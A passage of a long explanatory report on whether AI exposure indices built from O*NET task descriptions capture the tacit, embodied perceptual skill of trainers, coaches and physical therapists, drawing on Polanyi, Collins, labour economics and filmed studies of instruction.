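# Can measures of occupational AI exposure capture tacit, embodied perceptual skill?

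## The question and the ideas behind it

An AI exposure index scores occupations by how far artificial intelligence could do their work or greatly speed it up. Forecasters use these indices to estimate which jobs AI will replace, and most indices start from written descriptions of what workers do. Such descriptions suit occupations that deal largely with documents, but they less clearly suit coaches, fitness trainers, dance teachers and physical therapists, who watch a person move, sometimes with a hand on them, and correct them on the spot. These workers can put their skill into words only partly, so a score based on written descriptions may miss some of it.

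A client in a gym is squatting with a barbell across her shoulders. On the third repetition, her knees drift towards each other as she rises. The trainer sees it and says "push the floor apart" before the fourth begins, and the next squat is better. In about two seconds, he has picked out her knees from everything else that was moving, judged that the drift was a fault and not just the way she is built, decided that it was worth mentioning while she had a heavy bar on her back, and found four words she could act on. If a colleague asked how he knew, he could say something about knees and hips, but that explanation would not be enough for the colleague to do the same.

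A typical exposure index covers this moment, if at all, in one sentence about trainers watching clients and correcting their technique. That sentence gets a score, which the makers of the index combine with the scores for the trainer's other tasks, such as planning sessions and keeping records.

### From a job to a forecast

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do, or greatly speed up, an occupation's tasks. It does not measure the probability of losing a job. Substitution happens when AI, or a product built on it, does work that employers or clients used to pay a person to do. For example, a program that drafts training plans raises a trainer's exposure, but it substitutes for the trainer only when a client stops paying him and trains with the program instead. A trainer who saves an hour on plans may take on another client.

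Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) built their own index in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, but explicitly did not assume that AI's impact on an occupation implies that it will replace labour. They noted that new technologies have transformed occupations much more often than they have replaced them, and that an employer's choice between people and machines also depends on wages, demand and how the firm organises work. Users of the indices often overlook this distinction. Autor and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss.

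Many indices take their descriptions of work from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, which describes about 900 occupations by tasks, skills, abilities and working conditions. To forecast employment for trainers, researchers reduce the job to a list of written tasks, score it, and base a prediction on the score. Anything left out at one step is missing from the later ones, however carefully researchers do them. The resulting error can go in either direction. If the description omits the watching a trainer does, the job looks more like desk work than it is, and its exposure score goes up. If the makers of an index give zero to every task that needs a body, the watching counts as safe from AI even where a phone camera could do it.

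### What Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge

The idea that people know things they cannot put into words has a long history, but economists take their version from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known sentence, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge is tacit when a person uses it but cannot, or does not, fully put it into words.

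Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with cycling and swimming. A cyclist must know how to coordinate the muscular acts that keep the bicycle up, because she does it, yet she cannot say what those acts are and may have a quite mistaken idea of them. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness, which is of the thing we attend to, from subsidiary awareness, which is of the many things we rely on in order to attend to it. A blind man with a stick attends to the kerb at its tip and only relies on the jerks against his palm. Performance suffers when a performer turns his attention from the whole to the parts, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and seizes up, or a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

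On this account, perception works in the same way, which brings the theory close to the trainer's case. People can recognise a face among a million without being able to say how. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, observed that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and that words and pictures are not enough to pass the ability on. Movement can carry information that a still image lacks. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about. Polanyi also described medical percussion, in which a doctor taps a patient's body and interprets what he feels and hears. Percussion combines manual and perceptual skill, as a physical therapist's work does. Embodied perceptual skill here means this combination,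 the trained ability to see, hear or feel what another person's body is doing and to respond while it happens.

Coaches can teach without being able to tell all they know. Polanyi argued that an instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil bridges by her own effort. The squat cue "push the floor apart" is an example. It is false as a description, since the floor stays where it is, and it helps only because the client finds the right movement while trying to obey it. A phone can give the cue as easily as a trainer can, and the client still has to find the movement. The difficulty lies in choosing that cue for this client at this repetition, and in keeping quiet at the next one.

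Polanyi's claim was also narrower than many later uses of it. He was describing what the skilled person can tell, and he did not deny that someone else might find out more. Motion studies, he wrote, can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and this can help in training, although the learner must still discover the knack of putting them together. He even gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle: to correct an imbalance of angle α at speed v, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this, because no rider can calculate the curve in time, but a machine with a tilt sensor and a steering motor can. So a cyclist's or coach's inability to state the rule does not show that no machine could do the work.

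### Three kinds of tacit knowledge, and the coach's eye

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought Polanyi's term covered several kinds of knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorted them by what keeps people from putting them into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that the other person needs it. Early in his career, Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and he later concluded that much of what they learned from one another was relational. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living there. Collins's standard example is the rules of language, but riding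 a bicycle through traffic also requires collective knowledge in addition to balance.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins held that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He allowed that some genius might yet find a scientific explanation of the social. He objected when one reviewer treated a master craftsman as an example of only one kind of tacit knowledge, because the three kinds usually occur together. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but they can't judge how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective.

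A coach's eye is a similar mixture. Part of it is relational, such as knowing which faults matter in a beginner and which cue tends to work for each fault. Trainers would mostly explain this if asked, many have done so in books and videos, and software can use what they have written down. Another part is somatic, such as noticing a knee drift under loose clothing or feeling by hand that a patient's shoulder is resisting. On Collins's view, nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing this part, and whether one can depends on sensors, data and engineering. The rest is collective. Powerlifting gyms and rehabilitation clinics have different standards for a good squat, a ballet teacher's idea of a good line comes from a tradition, and every instructor has to know how much correction a nervous pupil will take and whether touch is welcome.

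If Collins is right, that last part should take longest to automate. But his standard case is language, and language models have learned to use it fluently from large amounts of text, without anyone writing out the rules. Collins could reply that machines still do not share in the social life that gives words their meaning, which is why he refuses to speak of machines as having knowledge. That reply matters less for a forecast about paid work, because a client pays for a useful correction whether or not its source "knows" anything. Collective knowledge may therefore give less protection than it seemed to in 2010, at least where many examples of it exist.

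### Why economists took up the idea

Economists took up Polanyi's ideas while trying to explain a puzzle about wages. Computers seemed to raise the demand for educated workers, and the usual account did not explain why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers substitute for workers in routine tasks, which a person can accomplish by following explicit rules, and make workers more productive in nonroutine tasks, which include solving problems and complex communication. Drawing on Polanyi, they defined nonroutine tasks as those people perform without being able to state the rules, such as driving through city traffic. They qualified this by referring to what programmers could not describe "at present".

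Autor later named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. He wrote in 2014 that many familiar tasks are hard to computerize "because we don't know the rules". On this view, the gym trainer is among the workers least likely to be replaced by computers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes, he wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, while it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. His claim is about which abilities engineers find hard to build, whether or not anyone can state the rules. A coach needs perception and mobility in unequal amounts, since watching a squat and commenting on it takes perception but hardly any mobility, while catching a falling bar or moving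 a patient's leg through its range takes both.

Machine learning weakened the argument that tasks are hard to automate when people cannot state the rules they follow. A programmer no longer has to specify what makes a sparrow a sparrow, because a system can learn to recognise birds from a large number of labelled pictures. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) lists tasks that economists had considered out of reach for machines shortly before a machine did them. They include driving, taking restaurant orders and naming a bird from a fleeting glimpse. An early type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper, and two American restaurant chains began using 100,000 tablets to take orders in the same year that economists called the task hard to automate.

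The list is good evidence that economists drew the line too early, but weaker evidence that machines had acquired the skill in question. The first driverless cars had a low level of autonomy. The tablets rely on customers to type in their own orders. The bird app that Susskind (2026) described in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* works from a photo, so someone has already photographed the bird. In each case engineers solved a modified version of the task that suited the machine. An app that judges a squat filmed from a fixed angle in good light would be another example, and the modified version may be enough for many paying customers.

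Autor and Susskind gave different explanations for why machines turned out to be able to do tasks of this sort. Autor's was that the software infers from human examples the rules that people apply without knowing them. If so, the machine is still copying human skill, and the coach's eye becomes exposed once enough coaches have been filmed at work. Susskind's explanation was more radical: a machine need not follow the rules people follow, stated or unstated. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched some 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. A system for judging pictures of skin blemishes drew on 129,450 past cases and matched dermatologists at telling which were cancerous. Judging blemishes by eye is the same sort of trained seeing that Polanyi's medical students spent weeks acquiring.

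If Susskind is right, the amount of tacit knowledge in a job is a poor guide to its exposure, and jobs with more of it may even be more exposed. He cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that AI can probably automate, now or in the future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. A practised trainer takes about that long to spot a knee drifting inwards.

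The argument depends on a clear measure of success. A chess program wins or loses, and a laboratory can establish whether a blemish was cancer. Success in coaching is harder to measure. The client's next repetition may look better while their confidence falls, or a fault may do no harm for a year. Even a machine free to use its own method needs a record of which corrections helped, and gyms seldom keep one.

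Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, does not infer that people will have nothing left to do. He points out that robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but a human cleaner is still cheaper. He adds that customers may prefer a person even where a machine does better, as audiences still prefer to watch people play chess. Exposure therefore need not lead to substitution, and customers' preference for people could matter a good deal for instructors, some of whose clients pay partly for the company.

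### Three possible answers

The scores may be about right for these occupations. An index can give a sensible score without measuring perceptual skill if it measures something that tends to accompany that skill, such as the need to be physically present. That score would then be usable for comparing a trainer with an accountant, but might not be once cameras made presence less necessary.

Measures of occupational AI exposure may overstate the threat to jobs that rely on tacit perceptual skill. A written list of tasks favours work that is easy to describe. For a trainer, that means plans, explanations and records, which language models handle well. If clients mostly pay the trainer to watch and correct them, a score based on the other tasks makes the job look more replaceable than it is.

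The measures may instead understate exposure. Researchers who assume that a job is safe because it needs a body or an intuitive eye will score it low, even though an engineer may be able to produce the same corrections as a coach with a camera and a large collection of filmed movement, using a method no coach uses. The answer may also differ between occupations. A physical therapist who works on a patient's shoulder with her hands is in a different position from a running coach who sees his clients only on video.

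## What coaches and physical instructors perceive and do

The trainer's two seconds in the gym are part of a cycle that recurs wherever one person teaches another to move. In this cycle, called the correction sequence, the instructor watches an attempt, picks a fault, intervenes, and watches the next attempt. Instructors can describe it only roughly from memory, so the best evidence of how it works comes from researchers who film lessons and go through the footage in tenths of a second. Most use conversation analysis, a method first developed to study ordinary talk, and examine pauses, glances and gestures as closely as words.

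These studies have small samples, and some articles cover only one episode. A researcher can see on film what an instructor did and what the learner did next, but not how the learner would have done without the instructor's help. Perception is even harder to study, because the researcher has to infer what the instructor saw from what she corrected.

A crochet lesson is an unusually complete example. Lindwall and Ekström (2012), in *Instruction-in-Interaction*, analysed two and a quarter minutes of a textile-crafts course in which a teacher showed a class how to make chain stitches and asked everyone to make ten. Most of the students could already crochet. The teacher spent most of the episode correcting one beginner, whom the researchers call Ben, until he could make the stitches, though not deftly. Crochet is easier to study than a squat because the hands move slowly and the yarn stays where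 the learner has put it. The researchers chose this episode partly because the skill was simple and the lesson worked, so it can't show how often such lessons succeed.

### Finding the fault

Ben held the yarn in a way that made crocheting almost impossible, and even after he wove it between his fingers, it did not stretch over his index finger. He caught the yarn with the hook from above instead of from below, and when he corrected this, the tip of the hook turned downwards. From the start, his thumb pointed upwards when it should have pinched the yarn, but the teacher did not mention it until she had dealt with how the yarn ran through his fingers. The film does not show whether she had noticed the thumb earlier and let it wait. Either way, the order was sensible, because the hook is hard to use until the yarn is taut.

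Choosing which fault to correct therefore depends partly on knowing which faults depend on others. A crochet teacher could write that order down, so this part of the skill is what Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. The teacher may not be able to write down how they notice the thumb.

Goodwin (1994) uses "professional vision" to mean the trained way of seeing that members of an occupation share and hold one another to. In the same patch of dirt, an archaeologist sees a stain left by an old building and a farmer sees soil for a certain crop. Goodwin filmed a professor at an archaeological field school mapping the side of a pit while a student called out measurements. When the student moved her tape measure to the wrong place, the professor said "No" before the student had read out a number, then told her to measure wherever the slope changed. The student knew what those words meant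 but could not find such a place in the dirt, so the professor came over, pointed, and described it as where it stops being flat. Similarly, a trainee in a gym can know what "the knees drift inwards" means and still miss the drift.

In team sports, a player can have perfect posture and still be in the wrong place because of what he can see from there. Evans and Fitzgerald (2017), in *You Gotta See Both at the Same Time*, examined how a basketball coach picks out correctable faults among many fast-moving players. Evans and Lindwall (2020), in *Show Them or Involve Them*, drew on about 50 hours of film of an elite Australian under-23 team. In the session they analyse most closely, the coach teaches defenders whose opponent does not have the ball to stand where they can see both the opponent and the basket. To spot a fault of this kind, the coach has to work out what a player can see, and do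 so for several players at once.

### Choosing the moment

An instructor who finds a fault has to decide whether to say anything. Råman (2018), in *The Organization of Transitions between Observing and Teaching in the Budo Class*, collected 31 moments when a teacher went from watching students to teaching them, from about eight hours of judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu classes in Finland. In one, a judo teacher bent forward to watch a beginner rehearse a throw, repeatedly turning into position and pulling his partner off balance without throwing him. Beginners at this throw tend not to squat low enough. The teacher let a poor repetition pass and praised the next, which was better. He waited for one more, straightened up, saw that the other pair were also between repetitions, and walked to the middle of the mat to call everyone together.

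In 25 of the 31 cases, the teachers went through the same five steps: they looked round at the students, moved to where everyone could see, said a loud word such as "okay", announced what was coming, and said "so" to begin. This regularity suggests that much of the timing follows a pattern that an observer can describe. But the teachers had to read the students to know when to start the steps, since they started when the pairs nearest them had finished an attempt. Råman was studying how teachers gather a class for a new technique, which is easier to time than a cue to one person under a heavy bar.

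A transcript of the judo teacher's words would include his praise but not his decision to say nothing about the poor repetition before it. Such silences may matter a good deal. Otte, Davids and colleagues (2020) describe practice as an athlete's own search for a movement that works, guided by information from the coach. On that view, a coach who corrects every fault does the athlete's searching for him. Their position paper argues for restraint but does not test it.

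### Words, sounds and demonstrations

When instructors intervene, they rely less on words than a written account suggests. A Swedish dance teacher told a class, in effect, that if the guys do this then they get the ladies to do that, but instead of saying "this" and "that", the teacher paused and showed each movement. Keevallik, in *Grammar and body movement*, points out that a grammarian would call the sentence ungrammatical, but nobody in the class was puzzled by it. Dance teachers also use sounds that are not words to convey how a movement should go, which Keevallik (2021) examined in *Vocalizations in dance classes teach body knowledge*. The text of such a lesson would leave out much of what the students were taught.

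*The Organization of Corrective Demonstrations Using Embodied Action in Sports Coaching Feedback* (Evans and Reynolds, 2016) identifies three phases of demonstration in film of powerlifting and basketball sessions: the coach arranges bodies and gaze so that the athletes can see, shows the error, and then shows the correction. To show the error, the coach has to be able to reproduce someone else's mistake. Contrasting the wrong version with the right one shows the athlete which of the many differences between the two movements matters. *Demonstrations in Sports Training* (Råman and Haddington, 2018) describes how martial arts teachers also break a technique into parts for their students.

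The basketball coach in Evans and Lindwall's film did several of these things at once. He stopped a drill and told the players that they all said they knew the rule but had still failed at it four or five times. Then he took a defender's position, knees bent and arms out, and called over a player named Bob to act as the opponent. When the coach said "he makes a move", Bob had to hear an instruction to move, while the players at the side heard a description of what an attacker does. The coach also checked that the line had worked for both Bob and the others. When Bob was slow to respond to such a line in another session, the coach repeated it and pointed again until Bob moved.

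Tact also affects how corrections are worded. Parry (2005), in *A video analysis of how physiotherapists communicate with patients about errors*, studied 74 filmed treatment sessions in four English hospitals, with 21 stroke patients aged 52 to 86 and ten senior physiotherapists. The therapists often pointed out errors indirectly and even ambiguously. This went against some of their professional body's recommendations, but Parry found good reasons for it. A patient who cannot manage a simple movement may find the failure humiliating, and the therapist needs that patient to try again.

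When a correction is ambiguous, the patient may not realise that anything was wrong. Parry's films cannot show whether the patients would have recovered faster with blunter therapists, but they do show experienced therapists giving up some clarity for the patient's sake. Anyone who scored the corrections for accuracy alone would mark the therapists down for this.

### Checking the next attempt

The crochet teacher often gave correct instructions that did not work. She told Ben to hold his thumb on the yarn, and he laid it there without pressing. This followed her instruction but did not help. She then tapped her own thumb against the yarn and finger three times and pinched, and he copied her. When he caught the yarn from above, she pointed to where the hook should go, then twisted the hook to the right angle, then took hold of it and led his hand round in a small circle. They made two stitches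 together, but when she let go, he went straight back to catching the yarn from above.

This time she said only "not from that direction" and kept her finger hovering near the hook while he tried again. He fixed the direction but turned the tip down, so she showed him how a thumb on the flat part of the hook would prevent this. He put his thumb there, got it wrong again, and protested that his thumb was now in the right place. It was, but she had been talking about the yarn. She demonstrated that part again, he managed it, and she left him to make ten.

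The teacher could therefore see from each attempt whether the fault had gone and how Ben had understood her. Earlier, when she asked him to hold the yarn closer to his finger, he said "okay" and adjusted it. She ignored the "okay", looked at the yarn, and told him to hold it closer still. Lindwall and Ekström contrast this with a university lecture, where the lecturer may not find out until the exam what the students understood.

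A squat leaves no product to inspect, so the trainer has to compare each repetition with his memory of the last. The client may also improve for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as a lighter bar or a better night's sleep. Success on the next attempt doesn't show that the client has learned the movement, either. Lindwall and Ekström note that a new manual skill is fragile until the learner has practised it. One learner, Ben, reverted to his old way within seconds of the teacher letting go.

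### What a hand can feel

Touch carries information both ways. When the crochet teacher pulled the yarn tight around Ben's finger, he could feel as well as see where she meant. If she had pointed from across the table, he would have had to guess which finger. A physical therapist also learns from touching her patient. By pressing along a shoulder or bending a relaxed knee, she learns where the muscle is tight, how far the joint goes before it resists, and at what angle the patient begins to brace against her. Palpation, the clinical term for examining by pressing and feeling, lets her adjust her pressure while she is still moving the limb.

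Athletes rely on touch as well. During his demonstration, the basketball coach turned his back on Bob, reached behind himself to grip Bob's waist, and told the players that he could see the ball and feel where Bob was. This lets a defender keep track of both at once. According to Evans's chapter *Intercorporeal (re)enaction*, re-enactments like this let players feel a fault and its correction as well as see them.

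Physiotherapists who treat patients by video cannot use touch, and they also see less. Clinicians in such sessions often cannot see the whole patient or watch the movement that interests them, according to *Technologies to Support Assessment of Movement During Video Consultations* (2021). In *Video analysis of communication by physiotherapists and patients in video consultations*, Seuren and colleagues (2024) studied how therapists and patients worked around this difficulty in three British specialist services, for long-term pain, orthopaedics and neuromuscular rehabilitation. An earlier study of the problem, *Doctor, can you see my squats* (Aggarwal, Ploderer and colleagues, 2016), drew on observations of ten physiotherapy consultations.

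These difficulties come from a limited view and a lack of touch. The therapist can improve the view by having the camera moved, or by asking the patient to step back for a full-length view and come closer again to talk. Goodwin remarked of his own films that any camera position already embodies a theory of what matters in the scene. Moving the camera cannot replace touch. A patient can press where the therapist tells her to and report whether it hurts, but she cannot say whether the joint feels stiffer than most, because she has not handled hundreds of others.

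Hospitals offer physiotherapy by video, which suggests that some of the work can be done without touch. Therapists can supervise exercises fairly well this way, but they cannot loosen a stiff joint. An index that gives the whole occupation a single score averages over both kinds of work.

### Movement, effort, fear, pain and attention

When a trainer sees a client's knees drift on the eighth repetition, his response should depend on the cause. If she is tired, he may end the set. If the weight frightens her, he may take some off or stand closer. If she is in pain, he should stop the set and ask where it hurts. If she is distracted, saying her name may be enough. The drift may look the same on film in all four cases, and the trainer tells them apart by other signs, such as the speed of the bar, her breathing, a glance at the rack, or what she told him about her knee last week.

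Some of these signs mislead anyone who does not know the setting. Yagi (2026), in *The Moral Organization of Postural Readjustments in Edo-Bayashi*, studied lessons in a traditional style of Japanese taiko drumming. Trainees have to kneel still in a formal posture while the teacher instructs, but the posture is hard to keep up, so they shift about. Yagi found that they time these shifts around the most important moments in the teaching. A newcomer who took every shift for a lapse of attention would be wrong, because the trainees are following closely enough to know when they can move.

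Perceiving a problem and correcting it are separate abilities. Some instructors notice a great deal but cannot explain it to a beginner, and others know good cues but give them at the wrong time. A business could split the job the same way, with a camera that flags when a client's form drifts and a person who decides what to do about it. Alternatively, a novice assistant could watch the client, type in what they see, and read out the cue that a language model suggests. The two halves of the job could differ a good deal in AI exposure, and the value of combining them would depend on how much the person doing one half needs to know about the other.

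### What coaches can say about their skill

Coaches often attribute such decisions to intuition. In *Tacit knowledge in expert coaching*, Nash and Collins (2006) objected to calling this intuition the "art" of coaching. (This is Dave Collins, not the sociologist Harry Collins.) They put more weight on how coaches build up their knowledge, recall it at the right moment, and use it to make decisions. On this account, intuition is learned knowledge that comes to mind quickly, and in principle researchers could study it and coach education courses could teach some of it.

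Interviews have been of limited help. Nash and Sproule, in *Career Development of Expert Coaches*, asked nine expert coaches about their careers, mainly to find out whether they could explain how they had come to be regarded as experts. The coaches could offer no real insight into it. This is what we would expect if their expertise were tacit, since they would know more than they could tell. But "expert" may also be a label people give coaches for their results, reputation or length of service, in which case some of these coaches may have had no special ability to explain.

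Nine interviews are not enough to decide between these readings. The coaches were also answering a question about their careers, and someone who cannot say what made her an expert may still explain well why she corrected the hips before the knees. A better method would be to film a coach's session, pause the recording at each correction, and ask her what she saw. Even then, like Polanyi's cyclist, she might give a plausible story instead of the real reason.

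### Whether two instructors would see the same thing

Conversation analysts usually follow one instructor and treat that instructor's judgement as the standard. In crochet, the yarn provides a partial check, because a stitch either forms or does not. Ben's classmate Deb also began to correct his grip on the yarn before the teacher did, so two people saw the same fault. Most coaching lacks such checks. If two trainers watched the same client and picked different faults, some of the judgement clients pay for might be noise.

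Goodwin's films of archaeology students give reasons to take this seriously. The students recorded the colour of soil samples by wetting a lump of dirt on a trowel, holding it behind holes in a standard colour chart and looking for the closest printed patch. Two students could disagree about the same sample, partly because the patches are glossy and dirt is not, and partly because many colours fall between two patches. They still entered one definite colour for each sample on the form, so later readers could not tell that there had been any doubt. Experienced archaeologists may agree more often than these beginners did. But the students had a sample that stayed still and a reference colour right next to it, which is more help than a coach gets.

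His other case is the trial of four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander filmed in 1991 beating Rodney King, a Black motorist they had stopped for speeding. The film became the main evidence for both sides. At one point, the prosecutor saw King lying on the ground and moving into position for handcuffs. In the same seconds, a police sergeant called as an expert by the defence saw the start of aggression, and pointed to a slight bend in one leg and a small rise of the hips. The jury acquitted the officers, but a second jury convicted two of them on federal charges. The case shows that a trained vocabulary can lead someone to read intention into a few centimetres of movement, and that the reading can convince people without the training. It does not measure how often honest observers differ, because each side in an American trial hires experts who will help it.

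Disagreement of this sort can be measured. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for the purpose, compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose that two trainers each watch the same 100 squats and each mark 20 as faulty, but only ten of these are the same squats. They agree on those ten and on the 70 that both passed, so pₒ is 0.80, even though each trainer passed half of the squats that the other marked as faulty. Two raters who each marked 20 squats at random would agree on about 68, so pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is 0.12 divided by 0.32, or about 0.38.

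Trainers could have a low kappa without guessing. They may hold different standards, as a powerlifting coach and a rehabilitation therapist do, or they may see the same two faults and disagree about which should come first. Researchers can partly separate guessing from these disagreements by showing a trainer the same film again a month later, because a difference in standards between trainers wouldn't explain why one trainer contradicts himself. High agreement would not prove that the trainers were right, since people with the same training may make the same mistake. The police defence rested on the claim that the academy had taught officers a shared way of seeing.

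Instructors' exposure to AI depends heavily on why they disagree. If several corrections would work equally well, the choice among them matters little, and a program that always named the most common fault would serve most clients about as well as an instructor. But the best correction may instead depend on something that one instructor knows about the client and the other does not. In that case the skill is real, and software that had only the film would also lack that knowledge. If both instructors got to know the client well, their choices should become more similar under the second explanation and remain different under the first.

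Coaches get feedback on a correction within seconds, but it takes years to find out whether they chose the right young players to keep. Rejected players also get less training, and few have the chance to show that the coach was mistaken, so a coach can grow more confident without growing more accurate. Sprint times depend little on who holds the stopwatch, but they don't measure how a player reads the game. If simple measurements did prove better than coaches at choosing talent, that would be a reason to distrust coaches' forecasts. It would not show that they correct players badly, because correcting a pass and predicting a career require different knowledge and offer very different chances to learn from mistakes.

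### What an index would have to register

An exposure index that captured this work would need to register the following parts of it separately, since a machine might manage some of them long before others:

- seeing a fault while the movement is going on, including faults in where people stand and what they can see from there;
- feeling resistance, tension or contact by hand;
- telling tiredness, fear, pain and inattention apart when they produce the same movement;
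- choosing one fault to correct, and knowing which others can wait;
- deciding when to speak and when to let an attempt pass;
- getting the correction across by words, sounds, demonstration or touch, with regard for the learner's feelings, and changing method when one fails;
- reading the next attempt for how the learner understood the correction.

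## From the job to a list of tasks

Exposure indices are seldom based on watching people work, and most rely on O*NET instead. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of how AI affects work, 16 of which used O*NET data.

### How O*NET writes and rates its sentences

Under O*NET's procedure, analysts research an occupation, review and revise its existing task statements, and write new ones. They work mainly from the internet because this is quicker and cheaper than surveying workers. According to O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*, a file of statements proposed for future surveys, they also use research on new technology, information from professional associations and feedback from surveyed workers. O*NET has also tried using ChatGPT to find tasks that involve drones.

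Workers can suggest tasks missing from the list. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts review these suggestions, using software for some of the sorting, and turn some of them into new task statements for later surveys.

For most occupations, O*NET randomly samples businesses likely to employ the workers it needs, then samples workers within them. Where such workers are hard to find, it recruits experts with at least five years' experience of the occupation as workers, trainers or supervisors. It aims for 20 completed copies of each of its three main questionnaires, but may stop looking for respondents once it can count on 15. It has been relying more on experts because response rates have fallen.

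Respondents judge whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often they do it. O*NET's *Task Statements*, a file of 18,797 sentences, classes a task as core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is 3.0 or more. All other tasks are supplemental. The public website converts importance to a scale from 0 to 100:

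score = (rating − 1) / 4 × 100

A core task therefore scores at least 50, but a task can score high without being core. In O*NET's *Coaches and Scouts*, directing physical conditioning programmes scores 80 (4.2 out of 5) but is supplemental, so under the rule fewer than 67% of the coaches must have found it relevant to their own job.

O*NET's *Task Ratings*, which covers 911 occupations, contains only scales for relevance, importance and frequency. The frequency scale runs from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", so a trainer who corrects clients forty times an hour gives the same answer as one who does it once an hour. The dataset therefore does not show how much of the working day a task takes up.

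O*NET updates these ratings for a batch of occupations at a time. By May 2023, it had updated 853 occupations with information from workers or experts, 738 of them more than once. A later release had new task ratings for 80 occupations, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

The survey's main users are employers, schools, public agencies that pay for training, and people choosing careers. Its designers wanted to help these users tell occupations apart, not to capture every subtle difference between jobs in different industries. One sentence about correcting clients may be enough for someone deciding whether to become a trainer.

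### Twenty-one sentences about a trainer

O*NET's *Exercise Trainers and Group Fitness Instructors* lists 21 tasks. Nine of them have some connection with the correction sequence:

| Task, in paraphrase | Connection with the correction sequence |
|---|---|
| Watch participants and tell them what to correct | Watching and intervening |
| Offer alternatives in class for different fitness levels | Responding to what the instructor sees, by changing the exercise |
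| Monitor progress and adapt programmes | Watching, over weeks |
| Assess a person's abilities, needs and condition, and design a programme | Watching, before training starts |
| Tell participants how hard to exert themselves | Intervening, about effort only |
| Teach and demonstrate the use of equipment such as weights | Demonstrating |
| Teach breathing techniques | Possibly correcting one kind of fault |
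| Teach sports by instruction and demonstration, allowing for what participants can do | Demonstrating, and possibly correcting |
| Adjust workouts for injuries or sore muscles | Responding to pain, by changing the exercise |

The other 12 tasks are planning routines and choosing music, enforcing safety rules, maintaining equipment, keeping stock of it, giving information on nutrition and lifestyle, giving first aid, advising on clothes and shoes, running recreational or therapeutic activities, planning physical education programmes, selling memberships and recording members' details, organising competitions, and advising on heat treatments and hot baths.

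Only the first line of the table describes the correction sequence itself: "Observe participants and inform them of corrective measures necessary for skill improvement." Someone who knows the job can infer from that sentence that the trainer has to pick one fault from several, decide whether to mention it, and find words that this client can use. But no statement in the list covers watching the next attempt to see how the client understood the correction, feeling a muscle or joint by hand, or telling tiredness from fear when both make the knees drift.

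The word "inform" may also mislead, because a reader who takes it literally will picture a message, which a language model can easily write. The teachers in the filmed lessons made many of their corrections by showing the movement, making a sound or moving the learner's hand.

The sentence is almost identical to one in the 2001 entry for *39-9031 Fitness Trainers and Aerobics Instructors* in the Standard Occupational Classification, which US agencies use to sort workers into occupations. That definition had to separate fitness trainers from other workers, and it could do so without explaining how a trainer notices a fault.

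An index that takes a simple average over the 21 tasks gives this line about 5% of the weight, the same as advice on hot baths. Some indices count core tasks double, as *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) did in producing the most widely cited exposure scores. Virginia VIEW's *Exercise Trainers and Group Fitness Instructors*, a careers page with the same tasks, classes at least seven as core, including this one. Doubling would raise the line's weight to about 7% if only seven tasks are core, and would leave it at about 5% if all 21 are.

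Giving a task too little weight can make the score too high or too low. Suppose a trainer spends half of the working day correcting clients, and the other 20 tasks have an average exposure of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI cannot help with correction at all, the simple average over tasks is 0.38, but the average weighted by working time is 0.20. If AI can do all of the correcting, the simple average is 0.43 and the time-weighted average is 0.70. The simple average therefore changes little with whether AI can do the main part of the job.

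O*NET's task list captures less of the perceptual skill of coaches, because none of its 27 tasks for them describes watching a movement and correcting it. The closest are instructing athletes in ways of moving the body (importance 85) and adjusting coaching techniques to athletes' strengths and weaknesses (86). Another task is evaluating athletes' skills, but its stated purpose is to judge their fitness and potential. Administrative tasks have similar importance scores, with 83 for checking that student athletes are academically eligible and 80 for arranging travel to away games.

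These figures may be accurate for a school coach who runs a team and drives the minibus. But "Coaches and scouts" also includes technical specialists who do little except watch athletes throw, and the survey averages all their answers. O*NET's short definition of the occupation mentions evaluating athletes to improve their technique, but the definition is not part of the task list, so an index that scores only tasks leaves this work out.

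### Perception elsewhere in the database

O*NET rates perception separately from tasks, in its ratings of each occupation's abilities, skills, knowledge and working conditions. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) explain in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* that abilities are lasting traits of a person, while skills are capacities that people develop. O*NET rates both for their importance to the job and the level the job requires.

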